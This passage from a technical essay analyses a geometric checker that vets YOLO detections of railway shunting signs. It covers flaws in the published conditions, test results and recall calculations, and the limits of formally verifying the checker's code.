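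The checker also rejected the real points signal that YOLO mistook for an Sh1 in one of Roßbach and Leuschel's test images.

### How far a stop sign can lean

The tolerance in condition 6 gives each sign a band of accepted angles. The last column shows the bands for a tolerance of 8 degrees.

| Claimed class | Expected angle | Accepted with 18 degrees | Accepted with 8 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
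| Sh0 | 0 | 0 to 18 | 0 to 8 |
| Sh1 | 45 | 27 to 63 | 37 to 53 |
| Wn7 | 90 | 72 to 90 | 82 to 90 |

The bands do not overlap, so one pair of outlines cannot pass as two different signs. Angles between 18 and 27 degrees, or between 63 and 72, fit none of them. For a stop disc to pass as an Sh1, both pieces must measure at least 27 degrees, and the network must also misclassify the disc as an Sh1. A slight camera lean would not produce that angle, but a disc hanging from a loose bolt might tilt that far.

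A lean of 20 degrees causes the checker to reject the detection even if the network correctly reports an Sh0, so the steering system receives no stop sign.

Roßbach and Leuschel's tests provide little evidence about such cases. The researchers varied their sign images by mirroring, rescaling and blurring them, adding noise and changing the brightness. They did not list rotation, so the tests did not systematically explore the edges of the angle bands.

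### Problems in the published formulas

Putting numbers into the formulas exposes several problems. These are inferences from what Roßbach and Leuschel published. Nobody has reported them as bugs in the prototype, and its code may differ from the printed conditions.

The size conditions, 3 and 4, compare an area with a length. The crop is 206 pixels high and wide, so taken literally they require each outline to have an area between 20.6 and 61.8 pixels. The pieces in the example are more than a hundred times too large.

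The limits more plausibly apply to each piece's share of the crop's area, because a well-framed disc then passes. If they applied to height and width, the pieces in the example would fail the 30% limit, since they are 157 pixels long, or 76% of the crop's width. The upper limit is still tight when applied to area. If the example disc filled the box from edge to edge, each piece would cover 29.95% of the crop, and with a slightly thinner bar it would exceed 30%.

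**Similar angles.** Condition 2 sets its tolerance as a percentage of the angle, so the permitted difference approaches zero as the angle does. The specification requires only that some pair exists, so either outline can serve as c₁, and the condition holds whenever the smaller angle is at least 80% of the larger. For example, angles of 40 and 50 degrees pass, but angles of 1 and 2 degrees fail.

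The condition has no effect for Wn7, because any two angles in the accepted band satisfy it (72 is exactly 80% of 90). It is strictest for an Sh0 that stands almost straight. If the camera in the example leaned less, and the pieces measured 1 and 2 degrees instead of 6 and 7, the checker would reject the stop sign. A fixed limit, such as a difference of at most 5 degrees, would avoid this.

Gruteser and colleagues later found that the checker rejected more correct stop signs than expected in particular scenes. They did not trace the rejections to a formula. Condition 2 may be the cause, but poor outlines could have the same effect.

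The angle formula may not distinguish an Sh1, whose bar rises to the right, from its mirror image. It uses only the horizontal component of the fitted vector v, but rising and falling lines differ in the vertical component. Whether this matters depends on which of the line's two opposite directions v points in, and the OpenCV manual states only that v is collinear with the line. For the same diagonal, (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, −0.707) both fit that description, but the formula gives 45 degrees for the first and 135 for the second.

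An old copy of the library's source code, with an Intel copyright notice from 2000, is more specific. It halves the output of a function that returns values between −180 and 180 degrees to get an angle t, then sets the vector to (cos t, sin t). Since t lies between −90 and 90 degrees, the horizontal component is never negative. If the checker's version of OpenCV works the same way, σ always lies between 0 and 90 degrees, and it is 45 degrees for lines at both +45 and −45 degrees.

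This is convenient for Sh0 and Wn7, because a lean of 5 degrees to either side gives the same result. But it also makes the checker accept as Sh1 a disc whose bar falls to the right, which is none of the three signs. A stop disc leaning 27 degrees in either direction can also pass as an Sh1.

Mirroring an Sh1 produces this wrong disc, and the papers mention no separate class for it. If the mirrored signs kept their labels, the tests could not expose the problem, and a checker that correctly rejected the mirrored disc would have scored worse. The repair is simple, since a formula that uses both components of v can distinguish the two diagonals.

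Resizing every crop to a square changes angles whenever the bounding box is not square, unless the code pads the crop first, and the papers do not mention padding. This often helps, because a disc seen from the side looks narrow and has a narrow box, and stretching the crop to a square makes the disc round again.

But a badly drawn box can have the opposite effect. Suppose the example disc fills the height of a box that is 2.8 times as wide as it is tall. Resizing squeezes the disc sideways, and each piece becomes about 84 pixels tall and 72 wide. A line fitted through all the outline's points then runs vertically, so the measured angle is 90 degrees. Each piece covers 10.7% of the crop, within the size limits. A straight stop sign would therefore meet the conditions for Wn7.

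This would require the network to draw a very poor box and also choose the wrong class, which seems unlikely for a round sign. But the checker is meant to catch the controller's mistakes, including unlikely ones. It could reject boxes that are far from square with one more comparison.

Roßbach and Leuschel explain condition 5 as a ban on overlapping areas. However, they define a contour as a set of points, and OpenCV stores only points on the outline. If one outline lies inside another, the two share no points and so satisfy the condition, even though their areas overlap.

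A framed board could wrongly pass the test if the network mistook it for a Wn7. For example, the outer edge of the frame might measure 70 by 140 pixels and the inner edge 62 by 132. Both edges are upright, and the areas they enclose, 9,800 and 8,184 pixels, are between 10% and 30% of the crop, so the pair would pass. OpenCV has a setting that returns only the outermost outlines, which would remove the problem, but the papers do not name the setting used.

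None of the six conditions requires the two pieces to be round or to lie on opposite sides of a bar, so two parallel planks of similar size could pass. The checker could also compare each outline with a half-disc, but that would add code to the trusted base and another way for a blurred but genuine sign to fail.

### Correct detections that fail

In the final report on KI-LOK, Leuschel and colleagues write that the method distinguished the three signs in 100% of cases in all their tests, provided that the image quality was sufficient. This condition excludes many of the difficult cases. They also acknowledge that the checker rejects some correct detections because the sign is too small in the image or the box has shifted too far.

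Small signs probably fail because the bar disappears. In the example, the bar's thickness is about 19% of the disc's diameter, so on a disc 12 pixels across it is just over 2 pixels thick. Blur mixes these dark pixels with the white ones around them, and the bar may become bright enough to count as white. If it does, the two pieces merge into one round region and the checker finds no pair. Enlarging the crop to 206 by 206 pixels cannot restore the lost detail.

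If the box around an Sh0 is too high, it cuts off the bottom of the disc, so the lower piece loses area while the upper piece stays whole. Condition 1 fails once the lower piece has lost more than 20% of its area. With the example's proportions, this happens when the box misses the bottom 13% of the disc's diameter. A sideways shift does less harm to an Sh0 because it trims both pieces equally. For a Wn7, the directions are reversed.

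A box can also be too loose. If the size limits are fractions of the crop's area, the example disc has to span at least 58% of a square box, or its pieces fall below the 10% minimum. The network may therefore identify a sign correctly and still fail the check because its box is inaccurate. Roßbach and Leuschel expect the checker to accept a correct class only when the box is "reasonably accurate".

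Adjusting the tolerances could rescue some of these detections, but it would also let more wrong ones through.

### A wrong detection that passes

Roßbach and Leuschel published one of the few false acceptances from their tests. The image meets every condition for Sh0 but does not belong to that class. They note that an angle tolerance below 8 degrees would have prevented the false acceptance, so at least one of the image's outlines must have measured about 8 degrees or more.

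Roßbach and Leuschel write elsewhere in the article that a correct checker removes all false positives. This image is a counterexample, because it passes even when the checker applies the six conditions as intended. They acknowledge, when discussing the conditions, that the definition allows such cases.

Reducing the tolerance to 8 degrees would make the checker reject every real stop disc that appeared to lean by more than 8 degrees. This would not be worthwhile for Sh0, because missing a stop sign is worse than reporting a false one. For Sh1 and Wn7, a false report is worse than a missed sign.

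The prototype uses the same tolerance for all three signs, but the method does not require this. A designer could keep 18 degrees for Sh0 and use 8 for the other two. A stop disc would then have to lean at least 37 degrees, instead of 27, to pass as an Sh1. It might be better still to base the tolerances on measurements of how far real signs appear to lean in a yard, but the papers report no such measurements.

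### Why other signs are harder

Leuschel and colleagues conclude that extending the method to other classes of signs and objects still seems unlikely to succeed. They give no reason there, but judging by the six conditions, it may be that the three discs are unusually convenient. All three consist of the same two shapes and differ only in a measurable angle, so once the rules worked for Sh0, the researchers could cover Sh1 and Wn7 by changing the expected value.

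The other signs in the project's original list of nine do not fit this pattern. For example, the waiting sign, Ra11, is a yellow W. Its outline has no pair of half-discs, and the conversion to greyscale discards its colour. A checker for it would need rules for the strokes of a letter and probably for the colour, each with its own tolerances.

Even the same signal can need a new rule when it is displayed differently. In the light-signal version of Sh1, each light appears as a round spot with no long axis, so a line fitted to one spot could point in any direction. The useful angle is that of the line between the two lights, which the present checker does not measure.

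Each new sign would therefore need its own code, which would have to be tested and proved, and the checker would gradually lose the simplicity that makes it worth having. Obstacles are even harder because they have no fixed shape.

In the final report, the group gives this verdict but also sees potential for further applications. Roßbach and Leuschel's 2025 article lists other types of objects as future work.

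The project also applied the approach to one other task, in which a network marks the pixels that belong to rails. The Düsseldorf group's program isolates the rails under the locomotive and calculates the angle of the curve ahead to catch results in which the rails bend the wrong way. Rails, like the discs, have a simple geometry from which a short program can calculate an angle.

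## What the checker gains and loses in tests

Roßbach and Leuschel ran the checker on two large sets of artificial images, one for the 2023 workshop paper and one for the 2025 article. In both tests it rejected nearly all the false positives. It also rejected between 9% and 19% of the correct detections, so a locomotive relying on it would have missed some signs.

### Making signs to test on

No public collection of railway images covered the three shunting signs, so Leuschel and colleagues in Düsseldorf gathered training pictures from YouTube videos and Google's image search and labelled them by hand. The set was too small to train a network from scratch, but large enough to fine-tune one, which means further training a network that can already find other objects.

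The researchers fine-tuned YOLOv8 in three sizes, nano, small and medium, which reached mAP50 scores of 0.83, 0.90 and 0.93 on held-back test images. This standard score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the hand-drawn box well enough.

The checker's own tests needed far more images, and Roßbach and Leuschel generated them. They took a small number of pictures of the signs and altered them with random combinations of five changes:

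- mirroring the sign left to right
- adding salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, at two strengths
- scaling the picture to a square of 50, 100, 213, 416 or 832 pixels and back again
- blurring it by averaging over squares 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide
- changing the brightness to 0.5 or 1.5 times the original

They then pasted one to four altered signs onto each frame of video filmed from a driver's cab. The 2023 set uses frames from the web and has 28,283 images with 43,638 signs. For 2025 they rebuilt the set with frames from their industry partners' videos, which resemble the case study more closely. The new set has 45,472 images with 74,935 signs. The article calls this double the number of images, but it is 1.6 times as many.

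Suitable real images are still scarce. *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (Diotallevi, Gudiño and colleagues, 2026) describes a German collection with over 7 million annotations. About 596,000 of them mark signals, but none of the 21 object classes is specifically for shunting signs. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (Bätz, Klasek and colleagues, 2026) excludes static signs from its signal class. Repeating the sign experiment on real discs would still require labelling many of them by hand.

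### Before and after the check

For each detection, Roßbach and Leuschel first decided whether the network was right and then passed the cropped box to the checker. In the table, a detection is "correct" if its class matched the label of the nearest pasted sign. The last column gives the difference between the two columns before it, along with the share of correct detections lost.

| Test | Network | False positives before | False positives after | Correct before | Correct after | Correct but refused |
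|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nano | 4,597 | 2 | 25,514 | 21,714 | 3,800 (15%) |
| 2023 | Small | 3,545 | 3 | 26,790 | 22,831 | 3,959 (15%) |
| 2023 | Medium | 5,944 | 0 | 22,728 | 20,460 | 2,268 (10%) |
| 2025 | Nano | 17,440 | 1 | 40,563 | 32,902 | 7,661 (19%) |
| 2025 | Small | 3,044 | 1 | 49,052 | 39,843 | 9,209 (19%) |
| 2025 | Medium | 10,135 | 0 | 41,598 | 37,793 | 3,805 (9%) |

Across the three networks, the checker accepted 5 of 14,086 false positives in 2023 and 2 of 30,619 in 2025. The article gives a precision of about 99.9982% for 2025, which matches the pooled counts, in which 110,538 of the 110,540 accepted detections were correct.

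The article's discussion treats correct detections refused by the checker as new false negatives, which is the sensible reading. Elsewhere, the article says that the results count them as false positives, but this doesn't match the figures, because the nano network would then have 7,662 false positives after checking instead of 1.

In their 2025 article, Roßbach and Leuschel asked whether a certifiable checker could considerably reduce false positives without significantly increasing false negatives. On this data, the checker clearly reduced false positives considerably, but the increase in false negatives is harder to call insignificant. Before checking, the small network had failed to report 25,883 of the 74,935 signs correctly, and the checker added 9,209 more failures, an increase of 36%. The increase was 22% for the nano network and 11% for the medium one.

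Leuschel and colleagues write that improvements to the algorithm had kept the loss of recall to a minimum. The counts don't show an improvement over 2023, since the share of correct detections that the checker refused rose from 15% to 19% for the two smaller networks and barely changed for the largest. But the test images also changed, so the two years are not directly comparable.

It is unclear why the checker refused so much less of the medium network's output. Perhaps that network draws tighter boxes, which pass the size limits and the area comparison more easily. It also made the fewest detections in both tests, so it may have detected mostly the clearer signs.

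### The time a check takes

A check took about 0.7 milliseconds on an Intel i5-12600K, an ordinary desktop processor. Roßbach and Leuschel report that the nano network processes an image in 2 milliseconds and the medium one in 8, but they don't name the hardware for these figures. They conclude that the extra time for the check is unlikely to be a major concern.

That seems right, although the checker runs once per detection and the network runs once per image. Checking an image with four reported signs takes 2.8 milliseconds, which is longer than the nano network takes to process it. The total would still be under 5 milliseconds, fast enough for more than 200 images a second. The lane-line checker for cars took about 250 times as long per check.

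Both papers give a single approximate running time. A system that must brake by a deadline also needs an upper limit, and a cluttered crop with many outlines takes longer to check than a clean one. The limit may not be hard to find, because the checker discards small outlines before it compares the rest in pairs. If every remaining outline covers at least a tenth of the crop and none overlap, there are at most ten outlines and therefore at most 45 pairs.

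### Recalculating recall

The 2025 article reports only a small loss of recall, from 0.71 to 0.66 for the nano network, and a large gain in F1, from 0.70 to 0.79. Neither the loss nor the gain follows from the article's own definition of recall, which is the ratio of true positives to all the signs in the data.

The published values do match a different formula, in which the denominator is the number of true positives plus the number of undetected signs. For the nano network, the number of undetected signs is the number of signs minus the number of detections:

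undetected signs = 74,935 − 58,003 = 16,932

recall before checking = 40,563 / (40,563 + 16,932) = 0.71

recall after checking = 32,902 / (32,902 + 16,932) = 0.66

The same formula reproduces the published recall of the other two networks, before and after checking. However, it wrongly leaves out signs that the checker refuses. Suppose there are ten signs, the network finds eight, and the checker refuses four of those. The system reports four signs out of ten, a recall of 0.4, but the formula gives 4 / (4 + 2) = 0.67 because it counts the four refused signs neither as found nor as undetected. It also leaves out signs that the network found but misclassified.

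Dividing by all 74,935 signs gives lower values and a steeper fall:

recall before checking = 40,563 / 74,935 = 0.54

recall after checking = 32,902 / 74,935 = 0.44

The next table shows the published 2025 figures next to this recalculation, which is not in the article. Each cell gives the values before and after checking.

| Network | Recall, published | Recall, recalculated | F1, published | F1, recalculated |
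|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 0.71 → 0.66 | 0.54 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.79 | 0.61 → 0.61 |
| Small | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.65 → 0.53 | 0.79 → 0.78 | 0.77 → 0.69 |
| Medium | 0.64 → 0.62 | 0.56 → 0.50 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.66 → 0.67 |

The 2023 paper calculated recall by dividing by all the signs. With the checker, recall fell from 0.58 to 0.50 for the nano network, from 0.61 to 0.52 for the small one and from 0.52 to 0.47 for the medium one. F1 fell for the nano and small networks and rose by 0.01 for the medium one. With the same formula, the 2025 results are similar. The 2025 article's claim that F1 improved in several cases depends mostly on the change of formula.

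A little algebra shows when a checker of this kind raises F1. If it removes practically all false positives and refuses a share r of the correct detections, F1 goes up only when

false positives before checking / real signs > r / (1 − r)

In 2025, the nano network had 17,440 / 74,935 = 0.233 false positives per sign. With r = 0.189, the threshold was also 0.233, so its score did not change. The small network had 0.04 false positives per sign against a threshold of 0.23, so its score fell. The medium network had 0.14 against 0.10, and its score rose slightly. Roßbach and Leuschel likewise say that a network with better precision benefits least.

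Even the recalculated values are approximate and probably too high, because the researchers did not match detections with signs one to one. If the network draws two boxes around the same Sh0 sign and labels both correctly, the count rises by two instead of one.

### What counted as correct

The usual score for a detector takes the position of the box into account. It is the intersection over union of the detected box and the labelled one, which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes 62 pixels square, one shifted sideways by 20 pixels, share 2,604 pixels and cover 5,084, so the value is 0.51. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, say that most applications require at least 0.5. They chose 0.7 for their own test, in which an aircraft had to find a runway.

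Roßbach and Leuschel matched each detection to the label with the nearest centre, and counted the detection as correct if the classes agreed. They acknowledge that this ignores how well the boxes fit, and say they left that out for simplicity.

The shortcut can miscount both refusals and acceptances. Suppose an image contains one pasted Sh1 at its left edge. The network misses it but mistakes a real points signal at the right edge for an Sh1. The nearest label is the pasted Sh1, 1,500 pixels away, so the detection counts as correct. If the checker then rightly refuses the points signal, this is counted as losing a correct detection, and if it wrongly accepts the signal, this is counted as a success.

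Some of the 20,675 refusals in the 2025 test may therefore have been good decisions, and there may have been more than two false acceptances. This is plausible because the video frames contain real railway signals that nobody had labelled. Roßbach and Leuschel write that they ignored these signals in the analysis, but they do not explain how they recognised and removed detections of them.

A box that overlaps a sign badly, for example by cutting off half a disc, counts as correct if the class is right, but the checker will probably refuse it. Under the usual scoring, many such boxes would have been false positives, and refusing them would have counted in the checker's favour.

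### Many copies of a few signs

The 74,935 signs in the second test are copies of a small number of pictures, and the papers don't report how many. If each kind of change applies at most once, one picture has 2 × 3 × 6 × 4 × 3 = 432 versions, counting "no change" as an option for each kind. Ten pictures would give 4,320 versions, so each version would appear about 17 times, with only the background and the placement of the noise differing.

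Dario and colleagues found that pictures of the same runway were too alike to divide at random between training and validation, so they treated each runway as a single unit. Bätz and colleagues used different places for training and testing. By the same reasoning, the sign test has as many units as there were original pictures. The test covered a disc with a worn bar, an unusual mounting or a layer of dirt only if one of those pictures showed it.

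The five changes also leave out much of what happens to a sign in a yard. None of them tilts the disc, shows it from the side or puts something in front of it, although the article describes them as simulating rough edge cases and occlusions. A disc partly behind a wagon could well fail the checker's area conditions.

All three networks processed the same images, so the 30,619 false positives are not independent trials. Many could be the same pasted disc, misread in much the same way on different backgrounds. If the checker refuses one of these, it will refuse nearly all of them. The rate of 2 in 30,619 therefore describes this set of images, not the chance that a false detection passes in service.

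The results would be more informative if the papers gave them separately for each kind of change. Dario and colleagues did this for five kinds of image damage at three strengths and found large differences. One of their monitors, which compares simple properties of an image with those of the training images, caught every faulty detection under heavy noise but only about a fifth under the mildest frosted blur. Readers cannot tell from the sign checker's published totals whether its refusals came mainly from blur, low resolution or the dark images.

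### Which signs the network misread

The tests also don't show which signs the networks mistook for which others. The published tables count dangerous false positives, such as an Sh0 disc reported as Sh1, together with harmless ones, so we don't know how often the networks read a stop sign as a proceed sign or how many of those errors the checker removed. The classes of the two false acceptances of 2025 weren't published either.

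Many of the false positives may have been harmless. When the Düsseldorf group later ran one of its networks on frames from real videos, Gruteser and colleagues noticed that it reported many stop signs that were not there. The checker rejected all the false detections in that experiment too.

The missing breakdown matters just as much for the refusals. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for any monitor of this sort. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the useful work the system loses. Safety gain can be negative, because a monitor can make a system less safe by rejecting a correct output.

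With the small network in 2025, the checker could have created more dangerous errors than it prevented. If a third of the correct detections it refused were stop signs, it hid about 3,070 real stop signs while removing 3,043 false positives, only some of which were dangerous. The third is only an illustration, and the result for a whole train depends on whether something else notices the missing sign, but the published totals can't rule this outcome out. The same assumption gives a much better balance between errors prevented and errors created for the nano network, which made almost six times as many false positives.

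The sign checker's results compare well with those of other monitors. Dario and colleagues combined three monitors for their runway detector. Together these caught about half of the images the detector got wrong and rejected about 39% of those it got right. The sign checker caught more than 99.9% of the false positives and rejected at most 19% of the correct detections.

The runway monitors' test was harder because its errors included runways that the detector had missed or located imprecisely. The sign test left out both kinds of error. Guerin and colleagues also warn that a monitor's results hold only for the network and conditions tested, so the sign checker's figures may not apply even to a better version of YOLO.

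### A network that was meant to fail

The network misses or misreads almost half the signs, which would make it useless on a locomotive. Roßbach and Leuschel say they did not need a good network. They made the alterations strong on purpose, to provoke many mistakes and see how the checker handled them. Leuschel and colleagues likewise say that the training was not meant to produce very good results, because the group needed examples of failure for its research.

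Roßbach and Leuschel want the checker to give extra assurance against dangerous false positives. They also say that the gain in scores was not the purpose of the work, and that they do not expect it to carry over to real systems. On this view, the recalculated F1 scores do little to weaken the case for the checker, because that case never depended on F1. The lost detections are still a drawback, whichever score is used.

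The reply is partly reasonable, because a network that made only ten mistakes would have been a poor test of a program for catching mistakes. But the kind of mistake also matters. A weak network on distorted images may report signs in places that look nothing like a disc with a bar, and the checker's geometric rules easily reject those. A better network would make fewer mistakes, but they might look more like real signs, so the checker could catch a smaller share of them.

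The networks did so badly partly because they were trained on real pictures and tested on artificial ones. Researchers usually face the reverse problem. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, describes how detectors trained on artificial images often do much worse on real ones, because the two differ in the objects' appearance, the background, the camera and the layout of the scene. A pasted sign differs from a real one in several of these ways. For example, its lighting comes from another photograph, and it may hang in the air without a post.

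Artificial test images can make a network look worse than it is. In *Train, Test, Re-evaluate* (2026), researchers trained a detector on real images of hands and then tested it on images of gloved hands. Its score fell by 47.3 points out of 100 on artificial images but by only 12.7 on real ones, so the artificial test overstated the drop by a factor of 3.7. The factor will differ for train signs, but the YOLO networks would probably do better in a real yard than they did here.

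Detectors can still do poorly on real images. Even after training on railway images, the best detector that Bätz and colleagues tried scored 35.1 out of 100 on light signals, at the same overlap threshold as the mAP50 scores of 0.83 to 0.93 above. The score may be lower because their pictures include small, distant signals, while people usually photograph the signs they post online from close by.

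It is unknown whether the tests overstate or understate how well the checker would perform in service. Heavy noise and blur may have caused refusals that would be rare in service, but the pasted discs never lean, which makes them easier to check than real ones.

### Stricter or looser

If the tolerances in the six conditions were wider, the checker would reject fewer correct detections but let more false ones through. Roßbach and Leuschel say a designer could adjust the tolerances either to remove more false positives or to give the network more leeway.

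The published results cover only one setting, which turned out to be strict. With the small network in 2025, the checker wrongly rejected 9,209 correct detections and accepted one false one. If slightly wider tolerances recovered 1,000 of those correct detections and let in 10 more false ones, precision would still be 99.97% (40,843 / 40,854), and recall would rise from 0.53 to 0.55.

The value of this exchange depends on the sign. With stop signs, trains would miss a thousand fewer signs but stop needlessly ten times. For Sh1 signs, the same exchange would prevent a thousand delays but produce ten false signals to proceed. These numbers are invented because nobody has published how changing the tolerances affects the two kinds of error.

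According to Roßbach and Leuschel, the checker refuses a correct detection either because the features fall slightly outside the permitted range or because the search for outlines fails. Wider tolerances help only in the first case, because in the second the checker has no pair of outlines to compare. The papers do not give the number of refusals from each cause, so it is unclear how much of the 9% to 19% loss a better setting could recover.

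To find out, someone would have to run the checker at many settings and record both kinds of error for each sign. The generated images would be enough for a first attempt, but a setting chosen using them would be fitted to the few discs in the original pictures. Choosing the tolerances for a real locomotive would require photographs of many different discs, and a second set to test the choice.

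## What has been formally verified and what has not

Roßbach and Leuschel have not formally verified the published sign checker, a Python prototype, though they designed it to allow formal verification. Tests on images measure how often the checker goes wrong, but only a proof can establish that its code always follows the six conditions.

Roßbach and Leuschel's 2025 article is inconsistent about whether the implementation has been verified. They define a requirement, REQ, that the implementation must accurately verify whether an image meets the sign specification for a given class. When they introduce REQ, they write that the work provides a verification of it in the next section. But they begin that section by saying that they have not yet verified the implementation in terms of REQ, and the section contains no proof. In the conclusion, they leave a verified version, in a type-safe language,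 to future work. The first statement may be missing a "no", because the same sentence adds that a verification "can trivially be obtained" in a production environment.

### Four claims behind one verdict

If the checker accepts an Sh1 and the locomotive moves off, the argument that this is safe depends on four claims, each of which needs a different kind of support.

| Claim | What could support it | Present state |
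|---|---|---|
| The code implements the six conditions | A proof about the program | No proof for the published prototype |
| The OpenCV routines compute outlines and lines correctly | A proof, or a check of each result | Assumed because of wide use |
| The conditions pick out real signs | Tests on labelled images | Two tests on artificial images, with known exceptions |
| A correct verdict on the sign makes the movement safe | A model of the train and the yard, with an analysis of hazards | Outside the checker |

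REQ covers only the claim about the code, and Roßbach and Leuschel state it on the assumption that the outline detection is correct.

### A proof for the pairwise comparison

The core of the checker is the search for a matching pair of outlines. Suppose it has already discarded outlines of unsuitable size and n of them remain. Let ok(i, j) mean that outlines i and j, taken in that order as c₁ and c₂, meet conditions 1, 2, 5 and 6. The search could then look like this:

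```
found := false
for i from 0 to n − 1:
    for j from 0 to n − 1:
        if ok(i, j) then found := true
return found
```

A proof starts from a precondition, which must hold before the program runs, and derives a postcondition, which must hold when it ends.

- Precondition: the list contains exactly those outlines in the crop that meet conditions 3 and 4, with their correct areas and angles, and a is the expected angle for the claimed class.
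- Postcondition: the program returns "true" if and only if some pair of outlines in the crop meets all six conditions.

A loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass, links them. Here the invariant is that "found" is true exactly when at least one pair examined so far satisfies ok. Before the first pass, no pairs have been examined and "found" is false, so the invariant holds. Each pass examines one more pair and sets "found" to true if that pair satisfies ok, so the invariant still holds afterward. After n² passes, the program has examined every pair in the list. Outlines missing from the list fail a size condition, so they cannot belong to a valid pair, and the postcondition follows.

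Both halves of "if and only if" are necessary. A program that always returned "false" would never accept a wrong sign, but it would reject every real one.

This short proof would expose a mistake that a programmer could easily make, which is to compare each pair of outlines in only one order. The order matters because condition 1 is not symmetric. For example, two pieces of 8,200 and 10,000 pixels pass if the larger is c₁, because the other may then measure from 8,000 to 12,000 pixels. They fail if the smaller is c₁, because the range is then 6,560 to 9,840 pixels. A program that tried only one order would reject some signs that the specification accepts, and its result would depend on the order in which OpenCV returned the outlines. Roßbach and Leuschel write that the checker evaluates the outlines in pairs, but they do not give the order.

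### Is it trivial?

According to Roßbach and Leuschel, it is enough to show that the implementation uses the correct values and makes the correct comparisons, which tools such as Z3 can do. This is fair for the loop above, and Jackson and colleagues' hand proof of their LiDAR checker has the same form. Z3 could check the comparisons inside `ok` by searching for areas and angles on which the code and the written condition disagree.

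The written conditions are the harder part, because they need correcting before they can be usefully proved. The prototype almost certainly does not follow the size conditions as printed, which would make it reject practically every well-framed sign. If so, the prototype does not satisfy REQ as written. A team could write new code to match the printed conditions and prove that it satisfies REQ, but the resulting checker would be useless.

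A smaller mismatch concerns the angle σ, which the specification defines as a positive whole number. The implementation's formula produces fractions, and a level bar has an angle of zero. An Sh0 piece at 18.4 degrees passes if the code rounds to whole degrees and fails if it doesn't. This would affect hardly any signs, but a proof requires a definite rounding rule.

Rounding in computer arithmetic could also make the angle calculation fail. The arccosine is defined only for inputs between −1 and 1. For a perfectly level bar the input is exactly 1, and a rounding error could push it out of range, for example to 1.0000001. The proof would have to rule this out, or the code would have to cap the input.

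"Trivial" is a fair description of the comparison loop, but most of the work is finding a specification worth proving, which no program verification tool does.

### "Proven-in-use"

The specification defines an image's outlines as whatever a contour detection algorithm finds, which makes REQ easier to satisfy than it looks. If the algorithm finds nothing in a dark picture of a real Sh0, the picture has no outlines and is not an Sh0 under the specification, so a checker is correct to reject it.

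Roßbach and Leuschel acknowledge that verifying the checker requires assuming that the computer vision routines are correct. They call these routines "proven-in-use" because many people rely on them, but add that nobody has formally verified them.

The wide use of findContours is evidence that it doesn't often return wrong outlines, because some of its many users would have noticed. It is weaker evidence about rare errors, because most users never compare the outlines with the truth, and someone would have to record any failures on small crops of shunting signs. A good record also applies only to a particular version of the library and particular settings, and it doesn't cover mistakes in how the checker uses the results. For example, OpenCV is working as documented when it returns one outline nested inside another, but the pair can pass condition 5 undetected.

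It should be possible to prove these functions correct because their task, unlike a sign detector's, can be defined exactly. A connected white region in a black-and-white image has a mathematical definition, and so does its border. Roßbach and Leuschel cite a border-following method from 1985. But verifying a general-purpose library optimized for speed would take far more effort than verifying the loop.

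Certified control may allow an easier approach, which Roßbach and Leuschel do not discuss. The controller could find the two outlines itself and put them in the certificate. The checker would follow each outline, confirm that every step leads to a neighbouring pixel with white on one side and black on the other, and calculate the enclosed area with a short sum. This would take findContours out of the trusted base. The checker would also no longer need to search for a matching pair, because the specification requires only one and the certificate would supply it. A controller that sent the wrong outlines could cause a false rejection, but could not make a bad pair pass. The checker would still have to convert grey pixels to black and white and measure the angles.

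### Why no proof can show that the conditions find signs

Roßbach and Leuschel report a false acceptance which shows that a crop can meet the conditions for Sh0 without showing an Sh0. Even with tighter conditions, proving that every accepted crop shows an Sh0 would require premises describing everything in a shunting yard that the network might mistake for a disc, and nobody has such a list.

Mathematics can prove more in the other direction, from the sign to the checker's conditions. For an ideal disc that is flat, clean, evenly lit and in full view, with a bar of known thickness, one could prove that the image meets the conditions as long as the disc leans by less than a certain angle and the box fits to within a certain margin. Such a proof would replace many test pictures. Testers would then need to measure how many discs in a yard are clean, evenly lit and in full view, rather than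 measure the checker's output.

### From a correct verdict to a safe movement

Even a correct reading of a sign may not justify moving the train. For example, an Sh1 beside a derailer does not give consent to move. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system can malfunction even when its software is provably correct, because the software's requirements rest on assumptions about hardware, people and other programs.

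Engineers developed Alstom's Zone Controller, the trackside computer that keeps metro trains apart, with full proofs that the code met its specification. The proofs could not show that the specified algorithm kept the trains safe. Alstom, the French engineering company CLEARSY and the University of Düsseldorf therefore built a second model that related the trains' real positions to the protected zones that the software calculated. The sign checker would need a similar model covering the steering system, the brakes and the map. The Düsseldorf group's formal model of the shunting yard supplies part of it.

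The map can also be wrong. In December 2019 a French high-speed train ran through a turnout at La Milesse at 165 km/h, where the limit was 100 km/h. Investigators found that its signalling system had displayed a permitted speed of 170 km/h because of an error in the track data that verification had missed. A locomotive that relies on a yard map to interpret an Sh1 is vulnerable to the same kind of error.

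In *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, Lecomte and Germain (2026) check ETCS data against formal rules, for example that two transponders in the same group lie at least 5 metres apart. They drew 147 rules from the European train control specifications. They could test 43 of these from the track data alone, and had written 22 of those 43. They stress that this work uses only the mathematical notation of the B method and produces no program. A railway project can therefore use B without proving anything about its code.

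### How the B method produces code

The B method starts from a specification in logic and set theory, called a machine. For the sign checker, the machine would contain little more than the postcondition above. Engineers then rewrite it in one or more steps, called refinements, adding detail until they reach an implementation in a restricted language that a tool can translate into ordinary code. At each step, the tool generates proof obligations, which are mathematical statements that must be true for the new version to agree with the previous one. For the pairwise comparison, engineers would have to prove, among other things, that the loop invariant holds and that the loops end.

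The standard tool, CLEARSY's Atelier B, proves what obligations it can automatically, and an engineer proves the rest. The best-known example is the driverless Line 14 of the Paris metro. Ter Beek and colleagues report more than 115,000 lines of B and 27,800 proof obligations, of which engineers proved 8.1%, about 2,250, by hand. The developers ran no unit tests on the safety-critical components but tested the integrated system. The sign checker's comparison code is much smaller than Line 14's software.

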